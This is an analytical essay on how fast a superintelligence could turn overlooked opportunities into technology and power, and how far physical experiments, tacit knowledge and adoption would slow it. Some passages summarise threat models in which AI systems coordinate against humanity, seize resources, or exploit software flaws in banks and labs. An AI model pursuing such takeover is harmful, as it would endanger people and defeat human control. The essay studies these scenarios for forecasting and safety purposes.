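# How much opportunity a superintelligence would find within easy reach, and how far physical experiments would slow it down

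## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is an AI system much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. None exists yet, and people who expect one disagree about what would happen in the months and years after it arrived. Some think it would notice many openings that humans have missed and turn them into new technology and power almost at once. Others think it would soon run into whatever slows human engineers down. Somebody has to build a device, test it, find out why it failed and build it again, and some experiments have to wait for cells to divide, however fast the AI thinks.

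The two sides' forecasts differ widely. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster quoted in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), thinks a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop things like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology (machines that build with single molecules) a year or two after starting work. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the economists Jones and Tonetti fit a model of automation to American data since the 1950s. Automation speeds up growth in their model, but the speed-up makes output only 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than it would otherwise have been.

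These numbers measure different things, since one concerns a spacecraft and another is a percentage of output. They also rest on different assumptions. Jones and Tonetti assume that automation arrives gradually, while Cotra starts from agents that are already superhuman. Still, Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap to a single disagreement over how much "weak links" hold back growth. A weak link, or bottleneck, is an input or step that limits the whole process however much the other inputs improve.

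Many people hold views somewhere in between. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a century of technological progress could happen in a decade. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues that building hardware and running biological experiments would limit even a "country of geniuses", but he also finds it implausible that such a country would add very little.

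The answer affects how soon governments need to prepare. If a government believes Cotra, it has a year or two to prepare for technologies that it could leave to its successors if it believed Jones and Tonetti. The answer also affects whether people could correct a mistake. They would have years of visible warning if an AI system had to spend years building factories before it became dangerous, but not if it needed only a network connection and a few days.

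### What "capability gains" can mean

Some of the disagreement is about words. People use "capability gains" to mean better AI, new technology, or more power or wealth from things that already exist, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others.

Better AI comes mostly from software research, such as new training methods, better data and cleverer ways to use computing power while a model runs. The experiments happen on computers, so the waits are short. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts the time to train a new leading model at about three months and treats this as the main delay in software. AI also improves with better chips or more of them, but these take longer. Bringing a new chip technology into the factories and printing a useful stock takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. An intelligence explosion,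 meaning rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI, could therefore involve anything from no construction to a great deal of it.

New technology here means the products of physical research and engineering, such as drugs, fusion reactors and nanomachines. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, the case for science-fiction technology within a few years rests on two claims. The first is that AI systems will far surpass human experts soon after they take over AI research. Epoch finds this quite plausible, or at least sees no bottleneck clearly strong enough to prevent it. The second is that enough of these systems could then build the technology in a couple of years. Epoch finds that almost nobody has worked out how hard any particular technology would be to develop, and an AI that excels at AI research might still have to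 wait as long as anyone else for a test reactor to be built.

An agent can gain power or wealth without inventing anything, by getting more of what already exists, such as money, computers, factories, weapons and people's trust. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and command more resources than they do, and would have the advantage if they coordinated against people. Because this argument does not depend on new technology, proof that fusion will take decades would not weaken it. Proof that AI systems can break into banks would likewise show nothing about nanotechnology.

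### Openings, headroom and waiting

An affordance is anything physical, digital or social that an agent could use to get what it wants, provided the agent is able to notice it. An unlocked door is an affordance for a burglar who tries the handle. A low-hanging opportunity is an affordance that takes little new equipment, data or time to use, and is unused only because nobody has noticed it or worked it out. A gold seam that every geologist knows about but no company can afford to mine is not a low-hanging opportunity.

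Headroom is the gap between what present technology achieves and what physical law allows. A lot of headroom does not mean that a lot is within easy reach, as the history of rockets illustrates. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for the motion of a rocket and used it to compare fuels. He concluded that liquid hydrogen and oxygen would leave the engine fast enough to carry a rocket away from Earth, while gunpowder would not. He was right, but knowing what physics permits, and even which fuel to use, left nearly all of the work still to do. Engineers had to develop pumps, guidance and engines that could survive their own heat, and Epoch AI notes that the first rocket to reach space flew 41 years after his calculation. Some of those years surely went to neglect rather than to failed tests, so the case does not show how long a superintelligence would have needed.

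Davidson and colleagues estimate the headroom for AI itself in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. Better software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude before it met physical limits, better chip technology by about 6 more, and more chip production by about 5 more, a factor of 100,000. The gain from chip production requires factories that each take years to build, though they allow that AI might find quicker ways to build them.

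An easy opening may need no new science. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, worries that somebody could use an AI with superhuman skill at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such an attack exploits flaws already in the code. The attacker needs a connection and the skill to find those flaws, and learns within moments whether an attempt has worked.

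Most engineering questions cannot be answered that quickly. Physical iteration is the cycle of building something, testing it in the world, learning from the result and building again. The length of this cycle matters so much because many of its steps are serial, meaning they cannot begin until an earlier step has finished. Doing more work in parallel does not save time on serial steps. If the design of the second prototype depends on how the first one broke, a thousand extra workshops will not produce the second one any sooner.

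Even when nobody is waiting for a machine, doubling the inputs to research may not double its output. A manufacturer who doubles every input can make at least twice as many goods. But Trammell (2026) observes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second research team that repeats the first team's work only produces another copy of the same blueprint, which is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only to the extent that they can divide the work and combine the results.

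### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a new tool makes a fraction s of it λ times faster while leaving the rest alone. The rest still takes 1 − s. The improved part now takes s/λ. So the whole job goes

1 / (1 − s + s/λ)

times faster than before. As λ grows, the term s/λ shrinks towards nothing, and the speed-up creeps towards 1/(1 − s) without ever passing it. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who made the point about parallel computers in 1967.

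Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expect superintelligence to move fast, explain the idea with a shopping trip. The example comes from *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The trip takes three hours, with two spent riding a horse to and from the shop and one picking out groceries. A car ten times faster than the horse would cut the travel to 12 minutes and the whole trip to 1.2 hours, making it 2.5 times faster. A car a thousand times faster than the horse would cut the travel to about seven seconds, but the shopping would still take an hour, so faster travel alone can't make the trip more than three times faster.

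The ceiling depends entirely on the share of the time that stays slow:

| Share of the time that speeds up (s) | Whole job, if that share goes 10 times faster | If it goes 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 67% (the shopping trip) | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up. To achieve it, the work that continues at its present pace can account for no more than a tenth of the time that progress takes today, even if all other work takes no time.

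Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the formula to commercial aviation. AI can help design a wing, but a manufacturer must still build prototypes, run thousands of hours of physical tests, convince regulators and set up new production lines, and airlines must then retrain pilots and replace their fleets. He supposes that AI could address perhaps 30% of this work, which gives a speed-up of about 1.4 times. He admits that the analysis is simplistic but still rules out a tenfold gain under any circumstances. His arithmetic is correct, but the 30% is a guess, and a guess of 90% would put the maximum speed-up at ten times.

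The formula also assumes that the slow part takes as long as before. If the shopper buys the car but also writes a good list and picks out the groceries in half an hour, the trip takes 0.7 hours. That is 4.3 times faster than at the start, a bigger speedup than any car alone could give. Nobody in the debate disputes Amdahl's law, and most of the arguments on either side are about whether the slow part is fixed or intelligence can shrink it.

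Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it can shrink a good deal, because thinking can replace some testing. A better reasoner may find that old observations already contain the answer, or may think of a faster test that works as well. They note that software engineers test half-finished programs all the time because a trial costs next to nothing, while the builders of space probes, who would have to pay for another launch, work hard to get the craft right beforehand and pack as many experiments into it as they can. People evidently do substitute thought for tests when tests are expensive, but these examples leave open how far the substitution can go, and space probes are not known for rapid development.

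What the slow part consists of also matters. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, lists legal agreements between universities, approvals for access to protected genomic data, visa delays and peer review, any of which can take months and some of which take years. A superintelligence might find a way round many of these, but it has no obvious way to speed up an experiment that must wait for a mouse to grow old. The slow fraction will therefore differ from one technology to the next. This is a reason to take up Epoch AI's proposal to define one technology concretely, fix some assumptions about how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control, and only then estimate how long they would need.

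### Where the argument began, and AI in late 2026

The mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, but the debate over experiments took its current form in 2008. On 22 May Yudkowsky published *That Alien Message* (2008), a story about how much a fast and clever civilization could infer from very little data. On 29 September Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, used his blog The Technium to attack what he called *Thinkism* (2008), the belief that thinking alone can solve problems. Kelly was answering an essay from the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In that essay a new AI solves protein folding within hours, emails orders to a dozen laboratories and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building better machines. Yudkowsky's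 story ends with much the same scheme, which also involves vials sent by mail.

AI systems in late 2026 are nowhere near that, but they do a growing share of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents now finish unaided an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR credits most of the acceleration to AI, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared with most of the key evidence redacted. The models' judgment lags behind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue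 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

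## The case that opportunities are plentiful

People who expect a superintelligence to move fast argue that humans have probably not found most of what there is to find. Yudkowsky, Soares, Cotra and the philosopher Nick Bostrom all think so. They seldom claim to know what a superintelligence would do. Their case is based on where they think humans stand among possible minds and how much better they think technology could get.

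### Why a better mind should find more

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that humans are barely smart enough to have built a technical civilization. Evolution raises intelligence slowly, so the first species able to start such a civilization would do so long before evolution produced anything much cleverer. If humans are therefore probably near the bottom of the range of minds that can do science, they have probably overlooked a lot.

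We learn little from this about how high the range goes. Culture may also explain what is credited here to individual brains. People had roughly modern brains for well over 100,000 years before anyone built a steam engine, and the changes in between were mostly in how many people there were and how much they had learned from each other. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who shares many of Yudkowsky's worries, argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky expects sharp jumps in AI ability partly because of a poorly applied analogy with primate evolution.

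The next premise is that small differences between human minds already produce large differences in achievement. Every human brain weighs about three pounds and runs on about 20 watts, yet some people never manage algebra, while John von Neumann helped found both game theory and modern computing. An AI system can fill a building and use as much electricity as a city, so it would be odd if more ability stopped being useful at the level the best human brains happen to reach.

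But achievement is an unreliable measure of ability, because most of the credit for a scientific discovery goes to whoever makes it first. Alfred Russel Wallace worked out natural selection on his own while Darwin was still holding back his book. Darwin is far more famous, but without him the world would probably have had the basic idea at about the same time.

Games show a deeper problem with extrapolating from people. Small children lose at noughts and crosses and adults don't, yet no intelligence can beat an adult who plays it correctly. In chess, even the world champion is far below the best possible play, and computer programs now beat him easily. Human players vary in both games, so we can't tell from variation alone which of them engineering resembles. The best scientists still seem to gain from being better than the merely excellent ones, which is some evidence that the limit in science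 isn't just above human ability, but poor evidence of how far above it is.

The premise about headroom has better support. Bacteria copy themselves within hours out of common elements such as carbon and oxygen, which no factory can do. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests that AI systems might eventually run on similar microscopic machines. Epoch AI gives a larger-scale example from exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to work out whether a technology that nobody can yet build is possible and what steps would lead to it. Armstrong and Sandberg used a published design for a self-copying space probe and a procedure for taking planets apart to argue that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to colonize the entire reachable universe.

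Together, these premises make it very likely that a superintelligence would notice things we have missed. But Yudkowsky and Soares need a further argument to show that it could use them without years of building and testing.

### Ways to think instead of wait

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* describes six ways a good enough thinker could spend less time on experiments. Solid examples support some of these, but others are closer to hopes.

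The easiest way to reduce the need for new experiments is to find the answer in old observations. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory before Einstein explained it, so his theory had passed one test years before the 1919 eclipse. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to AI systems that learn to control robots, sometimes entirely in simulation.

A thinker may also find a quicker test that is just as reliable. The eclipse test of general relativity came eight years after the theory, by one count. A civilization could have checked the theory's effect on clocks in less than a day, but only if it already had satellites.

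Many quick, imprecise tests can sometimes replace one slow, precise one. If the errors are independent, averaging n measurements shrinks the typical error by a factor of √n. A hundred rough strength tests on a new alloy can therefore match one test that is ten times as precise, and a laboratory with a hundred rigs can run them all in the same afternoon. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the tests share, though. For example, testing a drug on more mice won't reveal a harm that occurs only in people.

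It also helps to answer many questions in one round of tests. Suppose that one of a thousand blood samples carries a virus. A laboratory could split the samples into two pools, find out which pool is infected, split that one again and so on. This takes about ten rounds, and each has to wait for the one before. Alternatively, the laboratory could number the samples in binary and prepare ten pools, one for each digit. Each sample goes into the pools where its number has a 1. The laboratory tests all ten pools at once, and the pattern of positive results shows the number of the infected sample, so one round replaces ten. The test must be sensitive enough to detect one infected sample among about five hundred. If several samples might be infected, the laboratory needs more pools and more analysis to interpret the results. Yudkowsky and Soares think a very fast mind would gladly do the extra analysis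 to avoid another round of tests, because the analysis would take it less time.

Better equipment shortens the tests that follow. Instead of asking a laboratory to make many drugs one at a time, an AI might order a single bacterium that carries the genes for all of them. It might also find a bacterium that takes instructions by radio, so that it need not wait for technicians. Yudkowsky and Soares offer both ideas as questions rather than designs, and getting such a bacterium to work would presumably take some slow experiments. They also cite a real example, the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early after its methods and machines improved.

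An engineer who can't tell which theory is right can sometimes build something that works either way. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the GPS satellites, whose builders made it possible to keep time either with Einstein's theory or without it. One yes-or-no question requires only two versions, but ten independent ones have 1,024 possible combinations of answers. An engineer also can't deliberately prepare for an outcome that nobody has thought of.

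The time a project spends waiting is roughly the number of test rounds that must happen in sequence, multiplied by the length of each round. Twenty rounds of six months take ten years. If better thinking reduced this to five rounds of two months, they would take ten months. I have no evidence that any real project would shrink this much, but the two savings multiply, so an AI could go ten times faster without a tenfold improvement in either the number of rounds or their length.

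Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of software with space probes supports this. Humans build both, but they test far less when each test needs a launch. They also equip probes with general-purpose instruments controlled from the ground, so scientists can try new ideas without launching another craft. To a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours, a one-day test would feel like waiting 27 years, so it would have reason to treat almost every experiment the way we treat a launch.

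The comparison with probe builders is limited because they still do plenty of trial and error on the ground, even though they can't do much in space. They shake the craft, and they heat and chill it in vacuum chambers. They also prefer parts that have flown before. So they have replaced expensive tests in space partly with thought and partly with cheaper tests.

### Cotra's year or two

Cotra's forecast, which JS Denain and Anson Ho quote in their July 2026 Epoch AI essay, is the boldest version of the case that gives dates. She explained much of her thinking to Rob Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded on 20 October 2025. She expects that in the early 2030s AI will probably outdo the best human experts at every task a person can do remotely by computer. Such systems could use human labour to build robots for themselves. She imagines that within a year or two they could be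 running the factories that make their own chips, though she says she is very uncertain how hard this would be. She sees a pretty good chance that by 2050 the world will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers.

In a 2026 post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three milestones in automating an industry by asking what would happen if all the humans left. At "adequacy", the AI systems could keep making some progress on their own. At "parity", losing the AI systems would slow the work more than losing the people. At "supremacy", the work would go faster without people, as is already true of winning chess games. She thinks AI research is very close to adequacy and could reach parity a couple of years after that. Parity would give the field the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands, and she expects this to bring supremacy within another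 year.

The resulting systems would probably learn new skills, including physical ones, from far less data than today's AI needs. After that, she writes, automating the production of AI would mainly require installing AI in enough places and making enough robots and other machines for it to control. This includes automating mines, power plants and chip factories, and a sceptic will want to see the detailed reasoning for this step.

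The journalist Timothy B. Lee is one such sceptic. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Cotra discuss when AI systems could keep themselves running and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach that point within ten years, as she also wrote in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance within 20 years below 10%. They disagree partly about robots, but Cotra says they also disagree about how quickly minds far beyond the best humans could discover radically new technology. She thinks such minds might skip robots and develop tiny self-copying machines based on biology.

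Cotra doubts that physical bottlenecks, regulation or culture would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the AI was capable enough. Her reasons are that the industry is lightly regulated, its people like new technology, and it can take over the work of slow suppliers. These are decent reasons to expect quick adoption of things that work, but they have much less bearing on how long it takes to invent a spacecraft. Denain and Ho are right that the forecast needs a separate argument about the speed of invention.

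### More thought and better thought

The case depends partly on the quantity of thought and partly on its quality. Cotra and Piper say in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that a laboratory could multiply its workforce 100,000 times once AI can fully replace its employees, which is a claim about quantity. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a gain in quantity when they imagine a civilization of copies of Marie Curie and von Neumann running at 10,000 times our speed, because nobody in it is cleverer than von Neumann. The arguments from evolution and human variation concern quality, meaning minds that would see things von Neumann would have missed however long he had.

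Quantity is much easier to believe in than quality, because people copy software every day and buy faster computers to run it on. But quantity helps least when work has to wait for a test. A million fast copies of a good engineer will all be idle if they need the same test result and can't think of a way around it, whereas a better engineer might not need the test. The claim that AI could do without most experiments therefore depends heavily on quality, for which there is less evidence. Cotra's forecast uses both, since she expects a huge quantity of AI research to produce higher-quality systems.

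### Whether "it would find a way" can be tested

Critics of the fast view often feel that they can't win the argument, because whatever obstacle they name, somebody replies that a superintelligence would find a way around it. No experiment available today could disprove that reply.

Yudkowsky's answer comes from chess. A beginner who plays a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as a grandmaster. The beginner can still predict who will win. The rating system that chess players use even puts a number on it. A player rated d points above an opponent should score, on average,

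1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. None of this requires knowing a single move.

The chess example shows that we can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing the steps. But the prediction works because the players have a record of past games and start from a position that either side could win. A grandmaster facing a forced checkmate will lose to a beginner who sees it. Saying that a superintelligence "would find a way" assumes both that a way exists and that the AI would find it. The chess example supports only the second assumption. Whether there is a way to build a particular machine in a year with today's laboratories depends on the machine and the laboratories, however capable the AI is.

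Epoch AI suggests approaching the question without modelling a superintelligence, by asking what a billion AI systems could do if each were only as good as the best human experts. If somebody can show that these systems could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter systems surely could too. If it looks as though the expert-level systems couldn't, the two sides at least learn which extra ability they are arguing about. This method can show that something is possible more easily than that it is impossible, which helps the optimists, but it also requires them to produce a plan.

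Evidence from factories could also help. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she would like to see how much faster a solar panel plant could produce panels after thoroughly adopting AI. She also thinks each side has a ready explanation for the other's mistakes, which makes both slow to change their minds. People who expect slow change remember that earlier enthusiasts wrongly predicted that a new technology would transform growth. People who expect fast change think their critics assume there must be a bottleneck, and that the bottlenecks those critics name would lower the peak speed but still leave it far above today's.

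### Christiano's objection: weaker systems get there first

Christiano accepts much of the case for speed. He thinks the world could become unrecognizable within years, possibly months, of AI having large impacts, and that humans would have very little chance of controlling a server farm full of incredibly powerful AI whose goals conflict with theirs. But he objects in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that such a system won't arrive in the world as it is today.

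AI developers train their systems to do impressive things, so a system that could develop nanotechnology will have predecessors that did things almost as impressive. By the time it arrives, those predecessors will either have killed people in more ordinary ways or have greatly advanced human research. Systems that do what people want could also use up the "free energy", the openings that a hostile AI might otherwise have used to grow explosively. For example, if an earlier AI finds the flaws in a bank's software and the bank fixes them, a later, smarter AI can't use those flaws to steal money.

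This weakens the picture of one system arriving in a world full of untouched opportunities. It weakens the claim that the opportunities exist less, because somebody still has to take them, and technology still advances quickly if weaker AI systems do so. The weaker systems would also leave some opportunities that only the smarter system can see, and they may create others by building automated laboratories and robot factories that it could use. Cotra's expectations here are closer to Christiano's than to the sudden leap she finds in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. She thinks narrower and weaker AI will probably have changed the world a good deal before AI surpasses the top human experts.

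How much protection this gives depends on the gap between one generation of AI and the next. If each is only a little better than the last, and defenders can use it promptly, the later system will find most of the easy openings gone. If a company's AI improves enormously within a few months and the company keeps it to itself, everyone else will still be working through the openings the previous generation could find.

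## The case that progress waits on the physical world

Christiano's objection is about who would reach the opportunities first, whereas Kevin Kelly doubts that anyone, however clever, could reach most of them by thinking alone. He accepts that a machine smarter than people may well exist by 2045, but expects "not much" to happen the next day. On The Technium, he argues that "thinkism", his term for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, confuses intelligence with work.

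Kelly's main example is ageing. He argues that nobody could work out how a cell ages just by reading and thinking about every published paper, because the papers don't contain enough facts. Researchers would have to run more experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer can simulate a cell at great speed, but researchers must then check the simulation against real cells, where biological processes run no faster than before. Kelly has no doubt that AI will speed science up, but he thinks the time physical experiments take will often limit how much.

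Kelly attacks a scenario in which an AI invents nanotechnology within days, which is easier to refute than Cotra's, which allows a year or two. He also rules out instant discoveries in the first year, but he doesn't count the experiments that any particular invention would need, or ask which of them must wait for others. Kelly (2017) later listed the idea that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems among five assumptions for which he saw no evidence.

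The case gets stronger when we separate the reasons for waiting. An engineer with a finished design may have to wait because the process under study is slow, because nobody has measured something the design depends on, or because only people who have done the job before have the necessary skill. Safety testing, law and old habits may also keep a working device out of use. Extra intelligence helps much more with some of these delays than with others.

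### Slow processes

Suppose an engineer invents a coating for the steel legs of offshore wind turbines and wants to know whether it will last 30 years in seawater. Chemistry sets the speed of corrosion, however intelligent the engineer is. A plant breeder has the same trouble with wheat, which must grow and set seed before the next cross.

Researchers can study some long-term effects without waiting, because they have already happened. An engineer who wants to know how ordinary steel corrodes over 30 years can examine an old pier, and a researcher who studies ageing can examine old people. This doesn't work for a new coating, because no old samples of it exist.

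A better instrument may also give an answer sooner. The sociologist Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, describes an experiment that lets us put numbers on this. Physicists who wanted sapphire mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors needed to know how long a sapphire crystal goes on vibrating once something has set it going, as a bell does. The crystal's quality factor, Q, measures this. If the crystal vibrates f times a second, its vibration shrinks to about 37% of its original size in

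Q / (πf)

seconds. The crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so a Q of 100 million gives 13 minutes. Collins says a good measurement took about 20. No experimenter can make a good crystal fall silent sooner. But the vibration has already lost 1% of its size after eight seconds, and someone who could measure that loss precisely enough wouldn't need the other 20 minutes.

Most of the delay came from pumping air out of the chamber rather than from the crystal. Physicists at Glasgow spent two and a half hours on this before each run. A visitor from Moscow State University halved the time by accepting a poorer vacuum for all but the final measurements.

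A smarter mind could therefore shorten many waits that seem unavoidable, but an early measurement is only useful if it predicts what happens later. A crystal's vibration fades in a regular way, so early measurements can predict the rest. But a coating might look perfect for 15 years and then fail at a pinhole, and an engineer unaware of that kind of failure wouldn't know which early sign to look for. Kelly's argument is strongest for slow processes, at least for new things that fail late.

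### Facts that nobody has measured

The Wright brothers found no theory that could predict how well a propeller would work, according to a textbook from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University. Designers still had no good enough theory in 1916, when William Durand and Everett Lesley began testing propellers at Stanford. *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023) describes how they built a small wind tunnel and tested 125 propellers over ten years. They varied the twist of the blades and other features of their shape step by step, along with the air speed and rotation speed. Aircraft designers used the resulting catalogue for many years. Durand and Lesley also checked whether small models were a fair guide by comparing five full-sized propellers in flight with models of the same shape (*Comparison of Tests on Airplane Propellers in Flight*).

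Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian, used these tests as a case study in his 1990 book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. They show how engineers can produce good designs before anyone has an adequate theory. Engineers vary the features that seem to matter, record the results, and use those records to choose a design. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *Walter Vincenti*, he considered such engineering knowledge quite different from scientific theory.

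This method needs a lot of tests because the combinations multiply. Five features with five settings each would give 3,125 different propellers. Anyone who knew beforehand which features mattered, and how, could test far fewer. A later paper, *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests*, found a pattern in the results. It plotted the speed of the air behind the propeller against the speed of the blade tips, both as multiples of the flight speed. Over the range that matters in flight, the points fell on a straight line, whose slope depended mainly on the effective width of the blades. Two good measurements fix a straight line, so anyone who expected this could have tested each propeller at fewer speeds. But the analysis used data from the finished tests, and we can't tell whether anyone could have guessed the result without them.

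Vincenti had seen theory fail first-hand. In January 1946 Allen Puckett of the California Institute of Technology published calculations suggesting that a triangular wing at supersonic speeds would have less drag if its thickest part, a ridge running across it, were further forward. Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, recalls building two such wings, one with its ridge further forward than the other, and testing them in a wind tunnel. The wing with the forward ridge had more drag.

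Puckett's theory left out friction. Air close to a wing may flow smoothly or churn, and churning air produces much more friction. Vincenti suspected that this explained the result, but he couldn't see where the air was churning until he came across a method in a British report while browsing the laboratory's library. The method was to coat a wing with liquid and watch where it dried first, because churning air dries a surface faster. Vincenti's team took about a month to make this work at supersonic speeds. They found smooth flow over three quarters of the better wing but only one quarter of the wing that Puckett's theory favoured.

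Kelly could cite this story because the published theory gave the wrong answer and nobody knew until they ran the wind tunnel test. Yudkowsky could cite it too, because someone might have predicted the result from what was already known. Engineers had learned from years of slower flight that air tends to flow smoothly where the pressure on a wing is falling and to churn where it is rising, and they could already calculate the pressures with Puckett's method. A reader who knew the whole literature also wouldn't have needed luck to find the British method. That reader would still have wanted a test, because nobody had shown that the rule held at supersonic speeds, but would have saved time in the weeks of puzzlement afterwards.

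Probability theory gives a limit that no mind can think its way past. Suppose theories A and B both fit the data D. The odds between them are

P(A|D) / P(B|D) = [P(D|A) / P(D|B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

If both theories make the data equally likely, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the data leave the odds unchanged. A clever thinker may notice that one theory contradicts itself, or design an experiment that would separate them, but somebody must still run that experiment. Intelligence can therefore shorten the delay caused by missing facts, but not always remove it. The remaining delay depends on how many such ties between theories must be resolved before a given machine can be built, and Kelly doesn't estimate that number for any machine.

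### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by doing and never fully write down. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), a study of lasers, provides the best-known evidence of its importance in laboratories. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. It was small and cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built a simple version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he visited them to interview the scientists. He later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had spread.

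Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited a laboratory that already had one, telephoned it, or hired somebody from it. Even then they often failed at first, because the people they were copying didn't know which details mattered. One British laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it couldn't do. Another had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, which worked perfectly well.

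The study is good evidence that published papers weren't enough to build the laser from, but it doesn't rule out that fuller written instructions would have been. Some scientists held information back from competitors, and Collins thought the early articles were mostly meant to establish who had been first. He also accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything. A British and a French laboratory built an advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians.

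The sapphire crystals are a harder case. Moscow State University had reported Q values of up to 400 million, but for about 20 years no Western laboratory could get much beyond 50 million. The Glasgow group reached 100 million in June 1999, after a visit to Moscow and two visits from a Russian physicist. They learned to hang the crystal from fine silk thread and to grease the thread just enough. The Russian did this by rubbing it behind his ear or across the bridge of his nose, though some people's skin was too dry for this to work. They also learned from him to keep making tiny adjustments for days, when they would have accepted a repeated low reading as the answer.

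Collins distinguishes several kinds of knowledge that pass between people in this way. Some are trade secrets, and some are details that the expert doesn't think to mention and the learner doesn't think to ask about. Others, such as the right amount of grease, are easier to show than to describe. Some are habits whose importance neither person has noticed. The last kind consists of abilities like speaking one's native language, which people do without knowing how, though he doesn't think these explain any difference between Moscow and Glasgow.

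But somebody always learned the trick without a teacher. The Canadians had no working laser to copy, and an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had independently matched the Russian sapphire results with tungsten wire. A mind that thought of more variations to try, and kept perfect notes, might rediscover such tricks faster than people do. It would then gain a much larger advantage from copying. Every human physicist has to learn to grease a thread separately, while an AI system that had learned to do it with a robot arm could pass the skill to a thousand similar arms by copying a file. The first arm would still need to practise on real crystals, so a newcomer needs some rounds of trial and error to acquire tacit knowledge, but a superintelligence might have to go through them only once.

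### Getting a working device into use

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will be adopted slowly. They separate inventing better AI methods from developing useful products, and both from the spread of those products through the economy. They expect the large economic effects to take decades, even if the methods improve arbitrarily fast.

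Proponents of this view cite electricity as their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little by replacing the steam engine with an electric motor. The gains came when they rearranged whole factories around production lines, which required experiments in many industries and new ways of hiring and training workers.

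Physical experiments take even longer when failures are dangerous. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, took a few hours to become better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because large numbers of cars that drove badly could not safely practice on public roads. If a system has gone n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. American drivers kill roughly one person per 100 million miles, so a company that wanted to show directly that its cars were no worse would need about 300 million miles without a death. A thousand cars driving 100,000 miles a year each would take three years. Ten thousand would take under four months, but if the cars were dangerous, they would kill people ten times faster.

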